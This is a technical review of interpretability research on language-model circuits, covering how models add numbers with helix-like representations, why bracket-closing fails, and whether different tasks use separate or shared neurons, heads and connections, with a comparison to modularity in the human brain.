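A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so this is called a generalized helix. Each circle works like a dial that completes one turn every T numbers. To add two numbers, a model can add their angles. The table shows this for 36 + 59.

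| Numbers per turn (T) | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | last two digits are 95 |

The other dials are still useful because neighboring numbers on the last dial are only 3.6° apart. A small error there could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial for 10, neighboring numbers are 36° apart. The straight line helps with size, for instance by distinguishing 95 from 195.

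To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem and then patched in a fitted helix for the original number. In GPT-J, the helix raised the score of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's own activations. Principal components, a standard statistical summary, raised it by 6.1 with the same number of dimensions, and a polynomial raised it by 3.1. The helix did worse than principal components in three of five other tasks, including integer division, so it probably isn't the model's complete representation of numbers.

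They then traced the computation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the blocks build the new helix. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

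but they could not isolate this calculation in the network.

### Whether all three accounts can be true

The three groups measured different things, so much of the apparent disagreement disappears when we compare what they found.

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Unit | transcoder features | neurons | directions in the residual stream |
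| Main test | suppress groups of features | remove neurons that share a rule | replace activations with a fitted helix |

A neuron that reads from a dial can look like a simple rule. Suppose its output is ReLU(cos(36° × (s − 5)) − 0.9), where s is the sum. If s ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.1. If s ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is about 0.81, so the output is zero. Nikankin and colleagues would correctly classify this neuron as a rule for sums ending in 5, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would also be correct to describe it as a wave with a period of 10. Claude's last-digit path has the same function as the dial for 10, and the line and the dial for 100 could do what its rough-size path does.

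Ameisen and colleagues also consider the accounts broadly consistent, but they found features that a few waves don't describe well, such as one for sums that start with 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results also allow for other mechanisms. When they replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept only about 75% of the accuracy it had with those neurons' real inputs.

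The accounts differ most on how a model gets from two numbers to their sum. Claude seems to look up pairs of digits, while Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models they studied use trigonometry. Looking up pairs could also produce the helix for the sum, because the "6 + 9" feature would only have to write the position of 5 on the dial for 10. That would reconcile the two accounts, but nobody has shown that a model builds the helix this way.

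Nikankin and colleagues are probably right that there is no single procedure like the one children learn. But the phrase "bag of heuristics" understates how organized the process is. In Claude, features for the inputs activate features for pairs, which activate features for sums, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer to call it a "graph of heuristics". Other models may work differently. Gemma-2-9B, for example, splits numbers into separate digits and must have some way to combine them.

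### Good and bad mechanisms for closing brackets

If several mechanisms contribute to an answer, some may be much more reliable than others. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied this in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to complete code such as "print(str(str(123" with the right number of closing brackets, from one to four. Each answer is a single token. All the models could close one or two brackets, but most did badly with three or four.

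For every attention head, the researchers calculated which of the four answers its output favored most. Of CodeLlama-7b's 1,024 heads, 27 were right at least 70% of the time for exactly one number of brackets, six for two numbers, and one for all four. That last head was right almost every time, but the whole model averaged 96% because less reliable parts sometimes outweighed it.

One neuron shows how a useful component can also cause errors. It favors one bracket when its activation is negative, and both three and four brackets when its activation is positive. When the correct answer is four, the neuron helps rule out one bracket but also supports three. Rai and colleagues call this "noisy promotion". They found no heads or neurons that consistently favored an answer only when it was correct. "Interference" here means that circuits compete over the answer, which could happen even if no two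 of them shared a neuron.

The researchers then ranked the heads by reliability and strengthened the best ones by multiplying their outputs by 1.1 to 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy for three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening 20 heads in each of three larger models had little effect on general coding ability, apart from an improvement of 5.5 percentage points in Llama2-7b.

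These results support the idea of several mechanisms working in parallel. In Pythia-6.9b, two non-overlapping sets of four heads could each raise accuracy to about 100% for four brackets. But for each bracket count, the prompts repeated one line of code and changed only the number inside it, so a head could do well by recognizing the template without counting brackets. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate the effect.

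### Whether a language model is a lookup table of shallow circuits

A bolder interpretation of the arithmetic and bracket results is that a language model is a giant lookup table of circuits. Each circuit would take only a few steps, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A quick, mostly parallel process would select the circuits that suit the input, and the model would solve longer problems by writing out intermediate results and reading them back. This could explain why models often try one strategy after another instead of learning from the details of a failure, and why they can be very capable without single-mindedly pursuing a goal.

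The picture depends on one network holding an enormous number of circuits. One speculative estimate is that a model with a trillion parameters might hold up to a quadrillion, or a thousand per parameter. That is far more than it could hold if the circuits were independent. A model whose circuits shared most of their parts could come closer to that number, but it would be less like a lookup table and more like a set of general operations combined in different ways.

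The circuits may also do more in sequence than the picture suggests. One circuit's output can determine which circuit runs next, as "Texas" does in the Dallas example. A model can also pass on more than the words it writes, because attention heads can read the internal activations at earlier positions. In about half of the rhyming poems that Lindsey and colleagues examined, features for possible rhyme words were active at the line break, before Claude had written the next line. When they activated a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. Claude had therefore stored a plan that appeared nowhere in the text. The limit on depth still applies, because activations can only feed into later layers until the model writes another token.

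The helix is weaker evidence against the picture, because a circuit can be both general and shallow. The helix shows that models can learn a general method instead of memorizing every sum, but the method takes only a few steps, and even a one-layer transformer can learn a version of it. Evidence that a circuit is shallow also needs care, since cross-layer transcoders can make a long computation look short.

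If a model is a finite collection of simple circuits, developers might be able to make it safer by finding and removing the harmful ones. Checking each circuit separately would not be enough, though, because harmless circuits can combine to produce harmful behavior. Logic gates are about as simple as a circuit can be, and engineers can build any program out of them, including a harmful one.

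## Whether different tasks use different circuits

A traced circuit shows how a model handles one prompt or one kind of problem. To find out whether the circuit is specific to that problem, researchers have to compare it with circuits for other problems. Three studies from 2026 did this and seem to disagree. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Pengrui Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning. Li and Subramani found that removing another task's circuit could hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano found that language and arithmetic mostly use separate connections. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group counted as a circuit.

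### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". They used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference in answers at the last token of the prompt. They summed the estimates over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

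The top neurons for two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains. Ablating the top neurons for one task lowered accuracy on another by 25.9 percentage points if the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points if they came from different domains.

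| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 20 | 14.2% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs of ablated and tested tasks. Weighting the domains equally would give an average of about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant.

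The size of the effect also depends on the type of ablation. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt in the pair, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they used average activations instead in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains fell to about 0.6 points, so the domains still looked separate.

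### What an overlap of 13% means

Overlap here is again the Jaccard index, the number of units two circuits share divided by the number of different units they contain in total. If two circuits have ten units each and share five, they contain 15 different units, so their overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

Two sets of 2,000 neurons with an overlap of 12.9% have about 457 neurons in common, so even within a domain, more than three quarters of a task's top neurons are typically not in another task's top set. At 3.0%, two sets would have about 117 neurons in common. That is only 6% of each set, but far more than the two or so that random sets of 2,000 would share in a model with two million neurons. Tasks in the same domain therefore don't all use one fixed set of neurons, and the neurons used in different domains are not completely separate.

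They also look less separate when the sets are larger. The table's last column gives the overlap we would expect between two random sets of the same size.

| Neurons kept per task | Same domain | Different domains | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Ablation showed the same trend in Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the top 0.1% of neurons lowered scores by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 points in other domains, while removing the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The neurons with the largest effects are therefore fairly specialized, but many neurons with smaller effects serve several domains.

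Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce overlap without any shared reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues first ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but hardly any of the reasoning tasks. Overlap was still higher within domains than across them, but this difference mostly disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks. If similar wording were enough to produce the difference, it should have appeared for the reasoning tasks in GPT-2 Small as well. However, GPT-2 Small has about 200 times fewer parameters than the smallest of the six main models, so it differs from them in much more than its ability to reason.

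Second, they grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. Grouping by neuron overlap had scored 0.78 for agreement with the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The best measure of prompt similarity, from a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for similarity, but the estimated effect of domain was only 0.14 standard deviations with the sentence model, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with simpler measures. Similar meaning therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the overlap.

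### Heads, blocks, neurons and features

Li and Subramani compared six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, one easy and one hard. They measured specificity as the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is missing, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is missing.

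The researchers used two methods to find circuits. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts in a pair. Relevance patching takes a single gradient from a version of the model in which linear approximations replace the nonlinear operations.

| Unit | Method | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
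| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks overlap so much partly because most of their units come from a small set of MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and blocks, and only 26 of them are MLP blocks. A circuit made of the top tenth has about 23 units, and with integrated gradients nearly all of them were MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 23 of the same 26 blocks must share at least 20, so their overlap is at least 0.77 whatever the tasks are. In the Gemma models, Boolean logic and the task about two people had identical circuits. This shows only that both tasks need most of the MLP blocks, and the models may still solve them in different ways.

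Coarse units are sometimes task-specific, though. When Li and Subramani ablated the heads and blocks that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by an average of 25% on the other tasks. Addition was the only task with such a clear result.

The cut-off also partly explains the low consistency of neuron circuits. The top 10% of neurons in Gemma-2-2B is nearly 24,000 neurons. If only a few hundred of them matter much on a given example, the rest will be close to arbitrary and will differ from one example to the next. Keeping only the top 1% helps, but not enough, since the addition circuit then had about 350 neurons, at most 15% of the circuit for any one example.

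Li and Subramani tested whether sparse autoencoder features give circuits that are both consistent and specific, using Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 features per layer. On average, 17.3% of an example's feature circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for heads and blocks. Addition accounted for most of the improvement over neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. A dictionary four times as large did not improve consistency on the three tasks they tried.

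So features did not remove the trade-off, at least in this model. The autoencoders left between 6% and 53% of the variation in activations unexplained, depending on the layer. The feature circuits were about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, partly because the researchers took a tenth of the features that differed between the two prompts but a tenth of all neurons.

### Comparing connections

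Two tasks can use the same blocks but connect them differently. Suppose both use the same four MLP blocks, and each block can send information only to later ones, so there are six possible connections. If addition uses 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4, and a grammar task uses 1→3, 1→4 and 2→4, the tasks share all four blocks but no connections.

Kisako and colleagues compared connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their ten tasks included arithmetic in digits ("2 * 1 + 3"), the same arithmetic in words, and writing out a sum in words without solving it. The language tasks included subject–verb agreement and naming a word's category, such as "flower" for "roses".

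They took the top 2.5% of connections as each task's circuit and measured how well it could perform the other tasks. To do this, they left the circuit's connections alone and gave every other connection its value from a prompt with a different answer. A score of 1 means that the model prefers the right answer as strongly as it normally does, and 0 means that it does no better than if it had read the other prompt. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

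| Circuit found for | Arithmetic in digits | Arithmetic in words | Writing out a sum | Agreement | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Writing out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

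The two arithmetic circuits are nearly interchangeable, although one comes from prompts in digits and the other from prompts in words. This is good evidence that the circuits depend more on the calculation than on the vocabulary. Neither arithmetic circuit works for the agreement task.

The separation is weaker in the other direction. On arithmetic in digits, the circuits for agreement and categories score 0.24 and 0.29, while arithmetic's own circuit scores only 0.60. Kisako and colleagues give no scores for random circuits of the same size, so it is hard to know whether the 0.24 comes from something the tasks have in common or whether any 2.5% of the connections would score as high.

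The circuit for writing out a sum also does surprisingly well at solving it. The researchers suspect that writing out a sum needs far fewer than 2.5% of the connections, so its circuit includes some it doesn't need. When they instead used the smallest circuit for each task that scored above 0.85 on that task, the circuits for writing out sums did worse on other tasks, and the separation between language and arithmetic remained.

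They also looked for a common mechanism for parsing, since sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested parts. In the arithmetic version, the model had to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the language version, it had to identify the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence. The sentence-parsing circuit scored 0.18 on the arithmetic version, compared with 0.57 for the arithmetic circuit. Even the agreement circuit scored higher, at 0.31, so there is no sign of a general parser in these results.

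*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) had already found that measuring how much circuits overlap can lead to a different conclusion from measuring how well they perform each other's tasks. The study compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks were formal, testing whether the model gets the form of language right, for instance in grammar. The other five were functional, testing what people do with language, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with each other or with circuits for functional tasks, but they performed other formal tasks better than functional ones.

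Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may contribute heavily to several tasks. If so, counting the shared connections would understate their importance. The scores they report also fit Hanna and colleagues' finding that language has no single circuit. In Qwen3-8B, the agreement circuit scores only 0.25 on categories, and the categories circuit scores 0.07 on agreement.

### Why the three studies are compatible

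Li and Subramani's results for heads and blocks are compatible with those of Kisako and colleagues, because tasks that need most of the same blocks can still differ in how information moves between those blocks. Circuit size also matters, because two circuits are more likely to overlap when each includes a larger share of the model. Kisako and colleagues kept the top 2.5% of connections, while Li and Subramani started from the top 10% of heads and blocks.

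Two studies found specificity at the level of neurons, but they measured different things. Li and Subramani measured how much more a task depends on its own circuit than on other tasks' circuits. Han and colleagues always tested a different task from the one whose neurons they removed, so their 25.9 points show how much tasks in one domain have in common. Many of those tasks are very similar, such as adding two numbers written in digits and adding two numbers written in words. In Li and Subramani's study, the neuron circuits for the easy and hard science questions had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56, and no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19.

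Han and colleagues also didn't measure how consistently each neuron mattered across a task's examples. They added up each neuron's scores over all the examples, so a neuron could reach the top 0.1% by mattering a lot on some examples and very little on others. Their results are therefore compatible with neuron circuits that vary from example to example.

### What pairs of prompts leave out

All three studies find circuits by comparing pairs of prompts with different answers, so they miss units that behave the same on both. For example, comparing "The keys on the table" with "The key on the table" cancels out most of the units used for reading English and leaves mainly those that tell singular from plural.

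Han and colleagues report separate neurons for language and reasoning. Zeroing the language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores on tasks in other domains by only 0.7 points, which is good evidence that those tasks don't need these particular neurons. But the set probably didn't include neurons that every task needs to read its prompt, so the result doesn't show that the models reason without their general machinery for language.

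The choice of prompt pairs also affects which function the circuit performs. In the multiple-choice tasks that Li and Subramani used, the two prompts differed only in the order of the answers. Neurons that store scientific knowledge should have similar activations on both, so the "science" circuit may mostly find the letter next to the right answer. That would explain why, with relevance patching, the science circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86 with the circuit for questions about colors.

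Something similar may have happened with logic. In three of the four logic tasks that Han and colleagues used, one prompt asks which of two statements is right and the other asks which is wrong. Both prompts require the same inference, so the method could largely miss the neurons that perform that inference and instead find those that respond to the word "right" or "wrong".

### One task, several circuits

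Researchers choose what counts as a task, and a model might handle different examples of the same task in different ways. The usual methods would not reveal this, because they average over all the examples and return one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks in one dataset. One was addition, and the other was entity binding, where the model must say which object is in a given box when the prompt lists several objects and boxes.

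In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, on the same kind of scale as Kisako and colleagues used. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Someone who didn't know the dataset was mixed could easily have mistaken this circuit for one mechanism.

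The mixed circuit combined the two original circuits. Of its connections, 55% appeared only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Although the original circuits shared some connections, they could hardly do each other's tasks.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that differed in sentence structure, number of items or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and seven in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 when the prompt asked for the first object and 0.27 when it asked for the eighth.

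The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, because a one-way transfer could just mean that a larger circuit includes a smaller one. Overlap was a poor guide to which pairs would transfer. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both.

This is another possible reason why neuron circuits are inconsistent. Li and Subramani found such variation in the features of Gemma-2-2B. On the task about two people, accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples. When they removed each example's own top features, the correct name became far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the prompt's template, while the features that determine the name differ from one example to the next.

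Rai and colleagues propose sorting examples by which connections seem to matter for them, then finding a separate circuit for each group. These circuits differed in which examples they worked on, but the researchers treat them as hypotheses about separate mechanisms. If the approach works, it could help distinguish real variety in mechanisms from noise. It would also change what counts as consistency, since a circuit could be perfectly consistent on the examples where the model uses it and absent from the rest of the task.

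Consistency across examples may also change as a model learns. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. In the first 32 billion tokens, heads and blocks that recurred in at least 95% of examples made up between 44% and 67% of an example's circuit. For most of the later training, they made up less than about a quarter. The model may develop more varied ways of doing each task, but its accuracy on several of the tasks was close to chance for most of training, so the early circuits may have been consistent without doing anything useful.

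### Dependence on the method and the model

The circuits that Li and Subramani's two methods found for the same task overlapped less (0.23) than the circuits that either method found for different tasks (0.56 for integrated gradients and about 0.38 for relevance patching). Part of the gap for integrated gradients arises because that method selects nearly all the MLP blocks for every task in the Gemma models. At the level of neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.16.

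One way to choose between methods is to see which finds the smallest working circuit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They challenged the common belief that a circuit made of neurons must be much larger than one made of autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons had measured each MLP block's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this step, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Individual neurons are a more natural unit there because the block applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Switching from integrated gradients to relevance patching removed the remaining gap between neurons and features. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly all of the model's preference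 between singular and plural verbs, and removing them nearly eliminated it. (The same neuron at two positions in the text counts as two.)

So the circuits in earlier work looked large and diffuse partly because of where and how researchers measured them. But agreement is an easy case, because the task depends on one grammatical detail and the sentences follow a few templates. Arora and colleagues also report small sets of neurons for the steps from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues traced similar steps in Claude using features.

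The model's architecture may matter too. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance on a task.

| Task | Heads removed in Pythia | Heads removed in Qwen2.5 |
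|---|---|---|
| Working out who receives something | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Induction | 22 to 28, in the two larger models | 2 to 6 |
| Recalling facts | 4 to 135 | 1 |

The Qwen circuits also looked more consistent. In each Qwen model, the most important head for recalling facts was the same whether the test used all the facts the model knew or only those that every model in its family knew. In the two larger Pythia models, the most important head differed between the two sets of facts.

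But these results are weak evidence for concept-specific circuits. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads that share two sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects six heads. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head was in the first layer both for recalling facts and for working out who receives something. A first-layer head on which almost everything depends would be easy to locate without being specific to any task, and Venkatesh didn't test whether removing these heads also damaged unrelated tasks. For recalling facts in the smallest Qwen model, the paper gives the number of removals as one in one place and eight in another. Venkatesh also acknowledges that shared keys and values may not be the cause, because the two families of models differ in training data and methods too.

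### The comparison with the human brain

Han and colleagues use their results to argue the much broader claim that language models develop the same modular organization as the human brain, and that modularity may therefore be a fundamental property of intelligent systems.

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network by scanning people while they read sentences and lists of non-words, then looking for areas that respond more to the sentences. These areas respond to both grammar and word meaning, but not to arithmetic, computer code or reasoning about other people's thoughts. Kisako and colleagues also cite a study of patients with brain injuries who had largely lost the ability to use grammar but could still do arithmetic with nested brackets.

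In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues used this research to propose the distinction between formal and functional skills that Hanna and colleagues later tested. They noted that a language model's internal representations can predict how the brain's language network responds to new sentences, but did not claim that the two correspond one to one.

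AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the neuroscientists' method to language models, looking for units that respond more to language than to a contrasting input. Removing these units significantly impaired the models on language tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), which extends the approach to mathematics and to reasoning about other minds. Han and colleagues describe the AlKhamissi team's results for reasoning as mixed. The neuroscientists' method doesn't need pairs of prompts with different answers, so it can find units used for language in general, which would cancel out when comparing such pairs.

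The comparison to the brain has several problems, the first of which is scale. The brain's language network consists of areas large enough to see in a scan, where each point averages over a huge number of cells. The specialized transformer neurons that Han and colleagues found are scattered through the same layers as neurons for other domains, and Li and Subramani found little specificity in whole heads and blocks.

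The brain's language network responds to both grammar and word meaning. If language models had an equivalent, different language tasks should use mostly the same neurons, but in Han and colleagues' study, the neurons used for different tasks overlapped by only 9.9% on average. Hanna and colleagues likewise found no single network for formal language tasks.

The assignment of tasks to brain networks is also uncertain. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner, so they assigned those tasks based on what neuroscientists generally believe each network does. Hanna and colleagues cite critics of the underlying account of the brain. Some think it relies too much on brain scans, and others reject its division between the form of language and its use.

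Finally, language models are not an independent test of how intelligence has to work, because they learn from text that people wrote. Human writing already separates arithmetic, code and stories about people to some extent, and a model could pick up these divisions.

Han and colleagues suggest instead that separate neurons keep computations from interfering with each other, both when a model uses several at once and when it learns something new. They point out that a language model uses no extra energy when it uses more neurons, so saving energy cannot be the only reason for modularity. Avoiding interference between simultaneous computations fits the theory of packed circuits, in which circuits can share neurons if they are rarely active together. If this explanation is right, models should keep separate neurons for skills that often occur in the same text, such as grammar and social reasoning,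 but could share more neurons between skills that rarely do, such as code and social reasoning. Han and colleagues did not test this prediction.

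## Whether one circuit can serve several tasks

Circuits for two tasks can overlap even when the shared components perform a different operation in each task. A network can also learn the same operation in two places, so two tasks can use it without sharing any components. Counting shared heads or neurons doesn't detect either case.

### Learning addition twice

An early test looked at individual weights, because two tasks can use the same neurons for different computations. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and trained on/off switches for its weights to find the ones each task needs. The weights left on form the task's "mask". Gao and colleagues later used similar switches for nodes.

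The researchers found specialization but hardly any reuse. In a network that could either add or multiply two numbers, the operations mostly used different weights in the hidden layers, even though they shared the same inputs and outputs. Another network had to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A single adder would have been enough, since the network received only one pair of numbers at a time, but it learned addition twice. When the researchers removed every weight in the mask for a + b, accuracy on a + b fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on c + d was still 94%. A recurrent network also learned addition twice, and after the same removal its accuracy was 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d.

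Csordás and colleagues suspect that routing is the difficulty. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to convert both pairs of numbers to the same format and then send each result to the right place. Ordinary weights have to do this while also transforming the data. Transformers have an advantage here because they apply the same weights at every position in a text and attention can move information between positions. Even so, a transformer that had learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions used some weights only for particular combinations of commands, although the same rules applied to all of them.

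Networks may also reuse little between tasks until they run short of free weights. In another experiment, one network learned to recognize handwritten digits under a series of different pixel shufflings, and the researchers froze the weights it used for each one. Only the first layer had to change between tasks, so the network could have reused all the later layers, but it reused very little until it ran out of free weights. Language models have far more to learn, so they may have a greater need to reuse weights.

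### Shared heads in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found much more sharing between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to" with the recipient's name. In the other, it was given a description of, say, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and had to give the pencil's color.

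Of the 32 most important attention heads, 25 (78%) were common to both circuits. The circuits also follow similar procedures, in which some heads detect a repeated word, such as "Robert" or "pencil", and "mover heads" later copy the answer. They differ mainly in how the mover heads find the answer. For names, "inhibition heads" steer them away from the repeated name. For colors, other heads direct them to the object the question is about. Circuits don't always overlap this much. A known circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small shares almost no heads with the one for names.

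GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colors in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but gave no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colors, and did the same with a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 93.7%.

The researchers had to specify for the heads which colors were wrong, so the higher accuracy is not very surprising in itself. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because they attended less to the wrong colors, just as they attend less to the repeated name in the other task. This suggests that the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works the same way for names and colors, even though GPT-2 doesn't use it well for colors.

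In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) compared the circuits for ten string edits in a 58-million-parameter model trained for the purpose. The circuits for repeating a string, repeating its last symbol, and swapping its first and last symbols were also good at plain copying, which all three edits involve. Combining circuits produced subnetworks that handled tasks beyond those of the original circuits. However, the model was trained only on string edits, including combinations of them, so its training encouraged reusable parts more than usual.

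Function vectors are another form of reuse. They are compact representations of a demonstrated task, carried by some heads. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) constructs them for two Llama 2 models. It takes many prompts with examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, averages the output of each of 100 selected heads at the last token, and adds up the averages. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that such a vector can make a model perform the task in a different context, even one without examples. To some extent, they could also add vectors together to trigger more complex tasks.

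The same vector therefore works in many contexts, but it acts more like the name of an operation than the operation itself. It can make the model produce an opposite, but this doesn't show which parts of the model find the opposite or whether another operation could use the result.

### Different circuits for one computation

The overlap between two circuits' components doesn't settle whether they perform the same operation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that circuits with different components can perform the same one, using a copying task like the one induction heads perform. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. There were five conditions, four that each drew words from a single frequency band, from rare to very common, and one that mixed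 all four bands. The researchers searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialized. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for the same condition overlapped by 0.385 on average, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different conditions. This gap is small but statistically reliable, and many connections appeared in the circuits for only one condition.

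But the connections found for a single condition were not specialized for it. When Makou and colleagues added them to the connections shared by all five conditions, accuracy in Pythia-1.4b rose by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only one point. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions worked almost as well as a full circuit. Results for subject–verb agreement were similar.

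The likely reason is redundancy. If a model has several routes to the same answer, the search can remove any one of them without much harm, and tiny differences between prompts determine which one it keeps. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theorem on the existence of such alternative circuits in transformers.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models relied on attention heads for copying and on MLP blocks for recall. In these models, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

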